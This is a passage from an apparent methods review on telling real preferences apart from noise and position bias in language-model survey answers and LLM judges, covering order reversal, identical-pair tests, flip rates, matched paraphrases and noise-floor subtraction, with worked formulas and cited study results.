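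The newest evidence suggests that some randomness would remain even with clear questions and real preferences. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same two-option question twice within one survey, with other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had answered by coin toss. Rewording four questions to follow better survey practice did not make answers significantly steadier. Putting the same priming question before both copies also made almost no difference. The priming result is only weak evidence against Zaller and Feldman, because in their theory chance also affects which considerations come to mind.

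Jenke and King's own explanation is that human choice is partly random. In one experiment, they told people that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice, and asked them to vote in four such contests. Voting for A every time gives the best chance of being right, but about 45% of people split their votes. These people knew everything there was to know about the candidates, so a lack of information doesn't explain their mixed answers. Sampling from a language model at a temperature of 1 works in much the same way, since the software sometimes draws the less likely answer.

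The 23% average does not show how many people were guessing. It would arise if 46% of people tossed coins and the rest never changed their answers, or if everyone gave their usual answer 87% of the time. Researchers can rarely ask people the same question often enough to find out which is closer to the truth, but asking a language model each question 50 times would easily distinguish items it answers 50/50 from items on which it gives its usual answer 87% of the time.

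### Near-uniform answers to a census survey

Earlier language models answered surveys much as if they were choosing uniformly at random. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They read off the probability of each answer letter instead of sampling answers, and averaged the results over different orderings of the options.

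Their example is a question about whether a person has given birth in the past year. With "yes" as option A, the model gives A a probability of 0.82 and B 0.11, so "yes" gets 88% of the combined probability. With "no" as option A, the probabilities are 0.80 for A and 0.15 for B, so "yes" gets 16%. The average for "yes" over the two orders is 52%, close to an even split, although most people in the census answer "no".

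After this averaging, base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, split their answers almost evenly among the options on every question, whatever their size. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question but were still closer to an even split than to the census. Even for GPT-4, the model most similar to the population, only 6 of the 25 answers were closer to the census than to an even split.

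Near-uniform answers can make a model appear to represent a particular group of people. Suppose a model splits evenly on a yes-or-no question, one group splits 60–40 and another splits 90–10. The model's Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of distance in this study, is 0.02 from the first group and 0.51 from the second. The model seems to share the first group's views, but answers chosen by coin flip would get the same scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern across US states and in several opinion surveys. Earlier research had reported that base models were most aligned with people who had lower incomes, were politically moderate, or were Protestant or Catholic. In the survey behind that finding, these groups' answers were the closest to uniform. To support a claim that a model resembles some group, researchers therefore need to compare its score with the score that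 uniform answers would get.

A model that always picks option A also averages exactly 50% once the order of the options is balanced, so an average near 50% does not mean that the model was guessing. The probabilities in the birth question are much closer to this pattern than to a coin toss. The near-uniform averages are better evidence that the content of the questions had little effect on the answers than that the answers were random.

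These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the study's newest models date from 2024 or earlier. Jenke and King found a very different pattern when they had Claude, Anthropic's language model, play 1,500 survey respondents with specified ages, incomes, political views and other traits. Given the same repeated questions as the human sample, the simulated respondents changed their answers much less often than the humans did, so their answers were clearly not random. The answers could still contain a position bias, which would recur on both copies of a question.

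### Two copies of the same answer

For judge models, a researcher can build the null model into the question by asking the judge to compare two identical copies of an answer. Neither copy can be better, so the only correct verdict is a tie. With most probes, by contrast, nobody knows what an unbiased model would say.

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) made this into a formal test. Dark current is the small current that a light sensor produces even in complete darkness. In a judge, the equivalent is the share of identical pairs on which it prefers one copy.

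The result can depend on what kind of text is duplicated. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, declared a tie in all 40 comparisons of ordinary text, but it picked a winner in all 80 comparisons where both answers were empty or contained only spaces. Pooling the three kinds of input gives a failure rate of 67%, which misrepresents how the model judges ordinary answers. Usami and colleagues therefore report each kind separately.

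They then tested two Qwen models on 102 answers from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for systems that score answers. Each model judged them under neutral instructions and under strict ones, which told it to declare a tie unless one answer was materially better. None of the four combinations of model and instructions gave a false preference in its 102 comparisons. These results are compatible with any true rate up to about 2.9%. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no false preferences would be (1 − p)^102, which falls to 5% when p is 2.9%. Ruling out a rate of 5% this way takes at least 59 comparisons without a false preference. A later run with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, gave two false preferences in 102 comparisons under the neutral instructions. The observed rate was only 2%, but the upper limit was 6.0%, above the study's 5% threshold.

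A judge that always declares a tie would pass this test perfectly but be useless. Usami and colleagues therefore ran a separate test in which the judge compared the same answer with a worse one of similar length. Ties counted as failures, and to pass, the lower confidence limit on the judge's success rate had to reach 75%.

| Judge and instructions | False preferences on identical pairs | Chose the better answer | Lower limit | Useful enough? |
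|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 82% | 78% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 0 of 102 | 59% | 54% | No |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 87% | 83% | Yes |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 0 of 102 | 79% | 75% (just under) | No |

The strict instructions reduced Qwen2.5's wrong choices from 35 to 16 out of 204 but raised its ties from 1 to 67. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong verdict is than no verdict. A model can also pass overall and still do poorly in one area. A Qwen3.5 model passed both tests on 485 further items, yet under the strict instructions it agreed with the benchmark in only 38% of comparisons that depended on following precise instructions.

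A more serious limitation is that identical text may be too easy a test. A judge can declare a tie because two texts match word for word, and still be biased when equally good answers differ in wording. Llama 3.1 8B tied on every identical pair of ordinary text, but it never declared a tie between differently worded answers that met the same requirements on a checklist. In 58 of 60 such pairs, it chose the same position in both orders. Passing the identical-input test is therefore weak evidence that a judge has no position bias.

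Different but equivalent answers would make a harder test, though someone has to show that they are equivalent. Usami and colleagues did this for short computer programs by running each pair on every input in a limited range. All three judges they tested declared a tie on all 96 pairs, under both sets of instructions. The programs came from eight simple templates, so it is unclear whether the judges would do as well on essays, where equivalence is much harder to check.

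### When the model cannot declare a tie

Many probes force the judge to choose between A and B, even when the two are identical. For identical pairs, the useful measure is how often the first copy wins, which should be half the time if position has no effect. The share of these pairs with a winner is 100% by design, so it can't be used to assess the judge.

If the model picks the first of two identical copies 62 times out of 100, a binomial test shows that random answering would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. The same test was less informative for the 70 A answers, because the options in the dilemmas differed in content as well as position. With identical copies, only the position or its label could explain a preference. The answers should be sampled at a normal temperature, or the probabilities used directly, because temperature zero would make a slight preference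 look overwhelming.

Forced choice also hides how many items are near ties. A model may choose A whether its preference is strong or slight, and it has to choose even when it has no preference. If it has none and guesses at random each time, it will reverse about half of its choices between two runs, and a researcher could mistake these reversals for sensitivity to whatever changed between the runs.

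Allowing a tie or "don't know" helps, but how many people or models use the option depends on how it is offered. In a 1978 American survey that Smith describes, 4.7% of people said they didn't know where they stood between liberal and conservative when the question didn't mention that answer, and 22.4% did when it was offered. Qwen2.5's ties jumped similarly under strict instructions. The number of ties depends on how large a difference the instructions require as well as how often the model has no preference. A researcher can force a choice in one run and allow ties in another, then check whether the lean in the forced answers comes mainly from items that the model calls a tie when it can.

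## Reversing the order of the options

To look for position bias between options that differ in content, a researcher can ask each question twice, with the options in both orders.

### Stance and position effect

Suppose a question offers options X and Y. Let p₁ be the chance that the model chooses X when X comes first, and p₂ the chance when X comes second. Suppose also that the model's preference adds s to the chance of X in either order, while position adds d when X comes first and subtracts d when it comes second:

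p₁ = 1/2 + s + d

p₂ = 1/2 + s − d

Adding and subtracting these equations gives the two quantities separately:

stance: s = (p₁ + p₂)/2 − 1/2

position effect: d = (p₁ − p₂)/2

In the census question about giving birth, "yes" had a probability of 88% when it came first and 16% when it came second. The stance, s, is (0.88 + 0.16)/2 − 0.5 = 0.02, and the position effect, d, is (0.88 − 0.16)/2 = 0.36. A researcher who used only one order would measure s + d or s − d and could not separate the stance from the position effect. A model that always picks the first option has a stance of zero, which is easy to misread as indifference. If the first option is always labeled A, d also includes any bias toward the letter A.

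These formulas treat the pull as a fixed number of percentage points, which can't be right for a model that is already close to 0% or 100%. Log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), avoid this problem because they have no upper or lower limit. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that if position shifts the log-odds by equal and opposite amounts in the two orders, half the sum of the two log-odds gives the preference and half the difference gives the position effect. The idea long predates language models, and *DIAL* (2026) traces order effects in models of paired comparison to work by Davidson and Beaver in 1977.

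### How often noise alone reverses a choice

Many studies ask for one verdict in each order and report how often the winner changes. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, worked out how large this reversal rate could be if order had no effect. They used four families of open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, to write and judge the answers. Each family judged all six pairings of the four families in both orders for 194 prompts, which gives 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments.

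The winner changed in 55.4% of pairs overall. The rate was 78.8% for Gemma, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen.

Suppose that a judge has a stable preference and chooses its preferred answer with probability p each time, independently and regardless of order. The winner changes if the judge picks the preferred answer and then the other one, or the reverse. Each sequence has probability p(1 − p), so:

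reversal rate from noise = 2p(1 − p)

This peaks at 50% when p is one half. If p varies between items, the overall rate is an average of rates that are each 50% or less, so noise of this kind cannot push it above 50%.

Now suppose that the content of the answers has no effect and the judge picks whichever answer comes first with probability q. The winner changes whenever the judge picks the same position twice, because that position holds a different answer each time:

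reversal rate from position-following = q² + (1 − q)²

This is at least 50% and reaches 100% for a judge that always picks the same position. Gemma's rate corresponds to a q of about 0.88 and Yi's to about 0.63. The formula gives the same rates for 0.12 and 0.37, but the judges as a group chose the first answer 77.8% of the time, which suggests that the preference was for the first position.

Real judges can have both a preference and a position effect. The general formula for one item is:

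reversal rate = p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ = 1/2 − 2s² + 2d²

An item therefore reverses more than half the time only if its position effect is larger in absolute value than its stance. Gemma's reversal rate of 78.8% is far too high to be noise. Yi's 53.4% is weaker evidence, because it is only about 2.3 standard errors above 50% even if all 1,164 of its pairs are independent. All four model families date from 2024, and many judge models from 2026 show much less position bias.

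A rate below 50% is not enough to distinguish position bias from random inconsistency. Qwen's 42.1% could come from a judge with no position bias that picks its preferred answer about 70% of the time on every pair, or from a judge that always picks whichever answer is shown first on 42.1% of pairs and picks the same answer in both orders on the rest.

The 50% ceiling also assumes only two possible verdicts. If a judge can declare a tie, chance agreement depends on how often it uses each verdict (*mimeo*, 2026). For example, a judge choosing at random among three equally likely verdicts would change its verdict 67% of the time without any position bias.

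### Comparing the two directions of reversal

A sharper test looks at which position won in the pairs that reversed. The judge either chose the first option both times, which has probability p₁(1 − p₂), or the second option both times, which has probability (1 − p₁)p₂. If order has no effect, p₁ and p₂ are equal and so are these two probabilities. Otherwise, the difference between them is:

p₁(1 − p₂) − (1 − p₁)p₂ = p₁ − p₂ = 2d

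So half the difference between the two shares estimates the average position effect. Statisticians call this comparison McNemar's test, and it still works when the judge can declare ties.

Suppose that 40 out of 100 items reverse, and that the judge chose the first option both times on 36 of them and the second option both times on the other 4. Noise alone could easily produce 40 reversals, since the rate is below 50%, but it is very unlikely to produce such an uneven split. Under noise, each reversal is equally likely to go either way, and 40 coin tosses give a split at least this uneven about once in 5 million tries. The estimated position effect is (0.36 − 0.04)/2 = 0.16, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.11 to 0.21.

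If the 40 reversals split 20 to 20, the estimate is zero. The interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.06, so the test doesn't rule out a small bias in either direction. With 40 reversals, a split has to be at least 27 to 13 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

Two studies report the counts needed for this test. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) had 12 judge models compare 2,205 pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages. Zhang and colleagues had three models compare summaries at temperature zero. The percentages in the table are shares of all verdicts, averaged over languages and criteria, and the whole numbers are counts of pairs.

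| Judge | Study | First both times | Second both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mikhailov and colleagues | 45.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Mikhailov and colleagues | 22.1% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Mikhailov and colleagues | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5 | Mikhailov and colleagues | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Zhang and colleagues | 27 | 273 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Zhang and colleagues | 38 | 68 |
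| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Zhang and colleagues | 1 | 794 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 stands out because Ayyagari found that it almost never changed its verdict when the same prompt was repeated. The evidence for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is less clear. Zhang and colleagues describe it as practically unaffected by position, and the range of plausible effects in their statistical model includes zero. Yet if the pairs were independent, a split as uneven as 68 to 38 would occur by chance only about once in 200 times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash most likely has a small but real bias toward the second summary.

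GPT-4o-mini favored the first answer in one study and the second answer in another, so its position bias apparently isn't fixed. The studies used different tasks, prompts and languages, and they don't show which of these differences mattered.

### When position and content are mixed together

A third study of GPT-4o-mini shows why researchers have to analyze the two orders separately. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question, at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question differed from the majority verdict.

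Answer A won the majority on 21 of the 29 questions (72%) with GPT-4o-mini as judge and on 17 (59%) with GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan interprets the 72%, which is significant at the 5% level, as a bias toward the first position. But answer A always came from GPT-4o-mini and answer B from the larger GPT-4o. If A always came first, the result could reflect its position or its content, and Yagubyan acknowledges that the judge may have favoured text from its own model family. If the order was random on each trial, as Yagubyan describes, the effect of position would largely cancel out and the 72% would mostly reflect content.

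The study also counts 24 of the 29 questions as showing significant position bias, because their 50 verdicts split more unevenly than a fair coin plausibly would. But a judge that consistently preferred the better answer would also produce an uneven split. Counting A's wins separately for the trials where it came first and the trials where it came second would have given p₁ and p₂ for every question, which would have distinguished position bias from a preference for one answer.

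### Deterministic answers need a different null model

The 50% ceiling applies only when the judge's answers vary from run to run. For a judge that answers directly at temperature zero, p in the noise formula is close to 0 or 1, so the expected reversal rate from noise is close to zero. If the judges in a study answered deterministically, as they did when Awuni and colleagues repeated their experiment with smaller models, even a reversal rate of 42% would show that order matters.

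In Yagubyan's study, 2.8% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 7.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's still differed from the majority at temperature zero. A better baseline than zero is therefore the rate at which verdicts change when the researcher sends the same prompt again. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) measured this rate and the rate of reversal after a swap for five judges of edited images, requesting temperature zero wherever the service allowed it. Qwen 3.5 reversed 60.9% of its choices when the two images swapped places and 10.5% when the prompt stayed the same.

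Most reversals at temperature zero are therefore effects of order, but they do not necessarily show that the judge favors one position. Swapping two answers rearranges most of the text that the judge processes, which can change the choice in either direction when the answers are nearly tied. A suitable null model is that these changes are random in direction, so that reversals split evenly between the first option and the second. We can then compare 36 with 4 as before. However, the only source of chance is now the choice of items, so repeated runs do not count as extra observations.

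Temperature zero also hides the size of the position effect. The judge picks the first option in both orders whenever p₁ is above 0.5 and p₂ is below it. An item with p₁ = 0.52 and p₂ = 0.49 has a position effect of only 0.015, yet its verdict reverses every time the order is swapped. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in both orders on 794 pairs, which shows that its position bias was very consistent in direction, but not how strong it was on each pair.

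### Order effects that cancel in the average

Reversals can also split evenly when order has strong effects that go in different directions on different items. Suppose a model always picks the first option on 20 items, always picks the second on 20 others, and chooses the same answer in either order on the remaining 60. The reversals split 20 to 20 and the average position effect is zero, although order decides the answer on 40 items.

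Mikhailov and colleagues collected only one verdict per order, so DeepSeek-V3's split of 3.9% to 4.0% could reflect either stable order effects or noise. Running both orders twice, at a temperature above zero, would help distinguish them. If whichever option came first won in both orders in one run, a stable order effect would favour the first position again in the next. If the reversal was noise, another reversal would be equally likely to favour either position.

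*JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) provides evidence of this kind of cancelling. JEV is a commercial model that returns a probability for each option in a fixed set instead of writing text. As part of a replication of seven political science studies, it compared pairs of survey answers in both orders on two tasks. In one task, it judged which answer showed more knowledge of how interest rates are set. In the other, it judged which answer expressed more uncertainty about what would happen if the United States did not raise its debt ceiling.

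The reversal rates were almost identical, at 8.8% for knowledge and 8.5% for uncertainty. JEV's probabilities shifted toward the second answer by an average of 0.036 on the knowledge task, but toward the first by an average of only 0.003 on the uncertainty task. JEV's developer reports that the model generally leans toward the first option, which is the opposite of the knowledge result. Denney and DiGiuseppe conclude that the effect of option order depends on the question.

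Noise explains little of the 8.5% reversal rate on the uncertainty task. When Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated 493 identical requests, JEV picked a different winner in only 1.4% of them. If those requests were typical, changing the order caused most of the reversals, in directions that nearly cancelled out.

Many of these reversals may have been unimportant. On the knowledge task, about 98% of them came from the 31% of pairs where JEV gave its chosen answer a probability below 0.70. None of the 12,103 pairs with a probability above 0.95 reversed. Denney and DiGiuseppe's final scores for the survey answers were also nearly the same for both orders (correlation 0.982).

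Biases that cancel out in the average matter more when the result depends on close calls. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied judges that score answers against a rubric. Even GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the lowest average position bias, had a different top-ranked answer 21% to 38% of the time after reordering. Researchers should therefore report how the effect varies across items as well as its average. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) does this for Gemma 4. In one test condition, half the difference in log-odds was 0.17 in favour of the earlier option, and the effect was in that direction for 10 of 13 items. In another condition, the figure was 0.88, and the effect was in that direction for all 13 items.

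### What averaging over orders removes and discards

Counterbalancing means asking every item in both orders and averaging the results. The average of p₁ and p₂ is 1/2 + s, so the position effect cancels out for each item, whatever its size or direction. This doubles the number of calls to the model. If only the overall lean matters, the researcher can instead randomise the order and ask each item once, which covers twice as many items with the same number of calls. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found random shuffling sufficient when the aim was only to improve a judge's correlation with reference scores. But a researcher who asks each item in only one order can't tell which answers depended on position.

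Averaging the two orders removes the position effect but does not recover the preference the model would have shown without it. Suppose a judge would choose X 73% of the time if position had no effect, which is a log-odds of 1. Suppose also that position raises the log-odds by 3 when X comes first and lowers them by 3 when it comes second. The judge then chooses X 98% of the time in one order and 12% in the other, for an average of 55%. The stance, measured as the distance from 50%, has shrunk from 0.23 to 0.05 because the strong position effect leaves little room for content to affect the choice.

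Averaging the two log-odds, (4 − 2)/2, recovers the original value of 1. This correction requires good estimates of both probabilities and assumes that position shifts the log-odds equally in both directions. It fails if the model gives the same answer in every repeat, because the log-odds are then infinite.

With one verdict per order, averaging counts each pair whose winner changes with the order as a tie. At temperature zero, the judge in this example picks the first option both times, so its preference for X disappears from the results. Awuni and colleagues point out that this can hide a real effect. In their study, judges favored their own model family by 6.7 percentage points across all pairs and by 21.1 points among pairs with the same winner in both orders, though the researchers caution that the consistent pairs are a selected group.

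Some researchers drop pairs whose verdict changes when the options are swapped, instead of counting them as ties. In *Rehearse* (2026), this reduced the spread between runs from 5.1 to 1.7 points but left those pairs without a verdict. Huang and colleagues object that dropping pairs filters out unstable verdicts without resolving them. For Qwen 3.5, it would discard most of the data.

Dropping pairs whose verdicts differ between the two orders makes sense when the researcher needs dependable verdicts on particular pairs, but it exaggerates the judge's overall preference for one option. Suppose a judge with no position bias has a 70% chance of choosing X each time it judges a pair. It picks X in both orders on 49% of pairs, picks Y in both orders on 9%, and reverses its verdict on the other 42%. If the reversals are dropped, X wins 49 out of every 58 remaining pairs, or 84%. Counting the reversals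 as ties gives X 49% plus half of 42%, which is the correct 70%.

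## Comparing a suspected cue with paraphrases and repeated runs

Many suspected biases concern what a prompt mentions, not how its options are arranged. To test whether a patient's gender affects a model's diagnoses, for example, a researcher can change the gender in each case description, ask again and count how many diagnoses change. Researchers call this counterfactual prompting. The *flip rate* is the share of items on which the answer changes between two conditions, whatever the direction.

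A flip rate needs a control, because some answers would change if the researcher resent the same prompt, and others would change after almost any edit. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), audits of medical language models rarely include such a control.

### Why one edit changes several things

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, had five models rate the urgency of 9,346 emergency cases, each in a female and a male version. The share of cases whose rating changed between versions ranged from 9.9% to 43.8% across the models. The versions differed in both the patient's first name and the stated gender. With both changed, Gemini 3 Flash rated the female version as less urgent 1.34 times as often as the reverse. When only the stated gender changed, the ratio was 1.00. For DeepSeek V3.1, the ratio was 2.15 with both changes and 1.57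 with gender alone. Gemini's result therefore depends on the names, so calling it an effect of stated gender would be misleading.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue that every edit to a suspected cue, even a one-word edit, is a "compound treatment", a term from the study of cause and effect. Replacing "male" with "female" changes the patient's gender, but it also changes the text, and the change in wording may itself affect the model's answer. A researcher could also change the gender by editing the pronouns or adding a sentence. If these versions affect the answers differently, "the effect of gender" has no single value. Yang and colleagues therefore compare the edit with a paraphrase that keeps the meaning and changes about as much text.

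### Paraphrases matched on the amount of text changed

For each case, Yang and colleagues measured the share of tokens that the gender swap changed. They then had GPT-5.2 paraphrase the original, aiming to change the same share to within half a percentage point. In one case, a patient reports a "somewhat intense" ache after sneezing. The gender swap changed one of 58 tokens, so the paraphrase also changed one, from "somewhat" to "fairly".

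The paraphrase and the suspected cue need to change a similar amount of text because larger edits flip more answers. Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers about whether patients could look after themselves at home when paraphrasing changed 5% of the tokens, and 14% when paraphrasing changed 60%. A gender swap that looks important compared with a light paraphrase would therefore look harmless compared with a heavy one.

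They tried this on 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, after removing those where gender was medically relevant. A DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters changed 14.9% of its answers after the gender swap and 14.1% after the paraphrase, a gap of about seven questions. They then drew 919 questions at random from these, with replacement, 10,000 times and computed both flip rates each time. In 27% of the draws, the swap flipped no more answers than the paraphrase, so the gap could easily be chance.

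A larger DeepSeek-R1 model, with 70 billion parameters, changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.038). Gender seems to have had a small effect on this model beyond that of rewording. For both models, reporting only the change after the swap would have greatly exaggerated the effect of gender.

### Flip rate, divergence and signed change

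A flip rate misses any change that leaves the most likely answer the same. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, a model that always gives its most likely answer will still say yes. The Jensen–Shannon divergence does register this change. It compares the two answer distributions, P and Q, with their midpoint M:

JSD = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With base-2 logarithms, JSD is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. It is about 0.02 for the fall from 0.95 to 0.85. Yang and colleagues compute JSD for each item under both the targeted edit and the paraphrase, then use a paired t-test to check whether it is larger on average for the targeted edit. In their simulations, this test reliably detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed. Computing JSD requires the token probabilities, which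 some companies don't provide.

Neither the flip rate nor the divergence shows direction. A rise from 0.85 to 0.95 has the same divergence as the fall. When an edit can go either way, a regression can estimate a signed effect:

change in log-odds = β × direction + error

Direction is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. Suppose a model guesses whether biographies describe professors or nurses. Changing the subject of one biography from a man to a woman lowers the log-odds of "professor" by 0.6, and changing the subject of another from a woman to a man raises them by 0.4. Then β is (−0.6 − 0.4)/2 = −0.5. If both edits had lowered the log-odds by 0.5, β would be zero, because the change would not depend on the direction of the swap. To control for rewording, Yang and colleagues measure each change from the paraphrased version instead of the original.

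### Results with matched paraphrases

MedPerturb is a set of 100 patient descriptions with edited versions. Its creators reported that gender and writing style affected the treatment decisions of language models more than those of human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with two Llama 3.1 models. They used four edits (swapping gender, removing it, adding uncertain language and adding colourful language), three yes-or-no questions and five measures of change, for 120 tests in all.

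After correction for multiple testing, only five tests showed a significantly larger change than the paraphrases did, all for colourful language on the smaller model. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on either model.

The flip rates could have revealed only a large gender effect. If the swap and the paraphrase each independently flipped about 10% of 100 answers, the difference between the two rates would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. It would need to reach about 11 points to pass the corrected threshold. The divergence tests were more sensitive and also found no gender effect.

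A null result is more convincing if the same test finds an effect known to exist. When Yang and colleagues asked "Is this patient male?", the gender swap flipped 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger model's. Hardly any test would miss so large an effect. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) used a harder check, planting a disparity of 0.5 standard deviations in its data, and its method recovered 0.48.

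Yang and colleagues had two Qwen3 models classify 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses. For the larger model, swapping the gender flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did, but β was about −0.5, with an extremely small p-value. A shift of that size lowers a 50% chance of "professor" to 38%, but a 99% chance only to 98.4%. Few answers flipped because most biographies made the occupation obvious. The bias is clear and has a consistent direction, but it would rarely change an answer unless the biography was ambiguous.

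Their analysis of DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, is less conclusive. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00 across 70 scenarios. But none of the 14 changes of race, gender or age altered the answers significantly more than a matched paraphrase did.

All of these tests measured the size of changes but not their direction. Suppose one edit raises the log-odds by 1 in all 70 scenarios, while a paraphrase raises them by 1 in half of the scenarios and lowers them by 1 in the rest. The two would have similar divergences, but only the edit would shift the log-odds consistently in one direction. The DiscrimEval result therefore shows that the demographic edits did not change answers more than paraphrases did, but not whether they changed them more consistently.

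Signed tests need a paraphrase control too, because paraphrases can push answers in one direction. Yang and colleagues repeated a study in which GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, estimated the probability that a patient would be refused pain treatment. Changing the patient's race or gender significantly shifted the average estimate in 13 of 28 comparisons, before correction for multiple testing, while paraphrasing did so in all 28.

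### Subtracting the changes that repetition causes

Another control is to send the same prompt again. The share of answers that change is the *noise floor*. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract it from the flip rate:

excess = flip rate with the cue − flip rate on repetition

Suppose a judge model changes 26 of 100 verdicts when a fake citation appears in one answer, and 10 of 100 when the same prompt is run again. The excess is 16 percentage points.

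The study tested seven judge models and eight typed decision models, the class that includes JEV. Each model compared pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, with and without cues such as a citation, padding or an emotional tone. Most typed decision models almost never changed a verdict on repetition, so comparing raw flip rates favored them. By raw flip rate, the median typed model was more robust than the median 2026 judge model in eight of eleven tests. By excess flip rate, which subtracts the flips seen on repeated runs, it was more robust in only three.

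A permutation test within items checks whether the excess could be due to chance. If the cue has no effect, a prompt with the cue is just another repetition, so it shouldn't matter which answers are labeled as coming from the cue. The test shuffles these labels at random within each item 10,000 times and counts how often the resulting excess is at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

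With one cued prompt and one repeated run per item, the comparison depends only on items where exactly one of the two answers differs from the original. Suppose that 30 items changed only with the cue and 10 changed only on repetition. Shuffling the two answers within each item is then equivalent to tossing 40 coins, which gives a split at least this uneven about once in 450 tries.

For a very consistent judge, even a tiny effect is statistically significant. If its verdicts never change across repeated runs, six changes with the cue are enough for significance (p = 0.03), even among hundreds of items. Lukassen and colleagues therefore set a smallest effect of interest of 5 points and report a bias only when the whole 95% interval of the excess is above that threshold. Of 88 combinations of typed model and cue, 81 had a significant excess, but only 43 met this standard. The threshold is a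 judgment call, so they also report results for 2 and 10 points.

The table gives the excess in points for seven of their twelve tests and, in brackets, the number of models that met the standard for bias.

| Cue | Eight typed decision models | Five judge models from 2026 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone in either answer | 24 to 39 (8) | 29 to 38 (5) | 17, 30 |
| Fake citation in the better answer | 8 to 38 (7) | 26 to 35 (5) | 7, 14 |
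| Padding in the better answer | 2 to 14 (3) | 10 to 19 (5) | 7, 4 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 3 to 27 (5) | 1 to 6 (0) | 15, 3 |
| Answers in reverse order | 8 to 24 (8) | 1 to 6 (0) | 37, 21 |
| Note about a minority identity or other social group | 2 to 9 (1) | 0 to 2 (0) | 4, 3 |
| Neutral note | 2 to 5 (0) | −1 to 2 (0) | 4, 4 |

The excess for position is at most 6 points in the 2026 judge models. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B, the interval extends above 5 points, so a small bias remains possible. Newer judges have not improved on every cue, since emotional tone affects them about as much as it affects GPT-4o, and padding affects them more.

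Repetition is not always a sufficient control, as the identity test shows. The test added a note saying that one of the assistants was, for example, a refugee or a woman, while a neutral version of the note said "software engineer". Kev 4B, a small typed model, had an excess of 9 points with the identity notes, which counts as a bias, but it had an excess of 5 with the neutral note alone. Across the typed models, the identity notes changed no more verdicts than the neutral note did, so most of the effect came from adding any note at all.

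An effect can also remain after a control of this kind is applied. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) inserted "White", "Black" or the unrelated word "standing" at the same place in its prompts. On a selection task, "Black" raised the average F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of five models by 0.102, while "standing" lowered it by 0.008. The effect of "Black" relative to the control word was therefore 0.110.

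### What the excess can miss

Consider one item. The model chooses A with probability p under the original prompt and p′ when the cue is present, independently each time. Two runs of the original differ with probability 2p(1 − p). A run of the original and a run with the cue differ with probability p(1 − p′) + (1 − p)p′. Subtracting gives:

excess = p + p′ − 2pp′ − 2p + 2p² = (p′ − p)(1 − 2p)

The first factor is the *signed shift*, the change in the chance of choosing A. The second depends only on the model's original preference.

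| p | p′ | Flips on repetition | Flips with the cue | Excess | Signed shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 18% | 34% | +16 | +20 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 0 | +40 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 42% | 34% | −8 | +20 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 18% | 34% | +16 | −20 |

At p = 0.5, the excess is zero no matter how strong the cue is, because the original answer is equally likely to be either option and any second answer disagrees with it half the time. The excess is negative when the cue strengthens the model's existing preference, because its answers become more consistent, and positive only when the cue shifts answers away from that preference.

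Averaging over items can still hide a bias. Suppose a cue raises the chance of answer A from 20% to 30% on half of the items and from 80% to 90% on the rest. Runs with and without the cue then disagree more often than repeated runs without it on the first half, by 6 points, and less often on the second half, also by 6 points. The average difference is zero, even though the cue favors A equally on every item.

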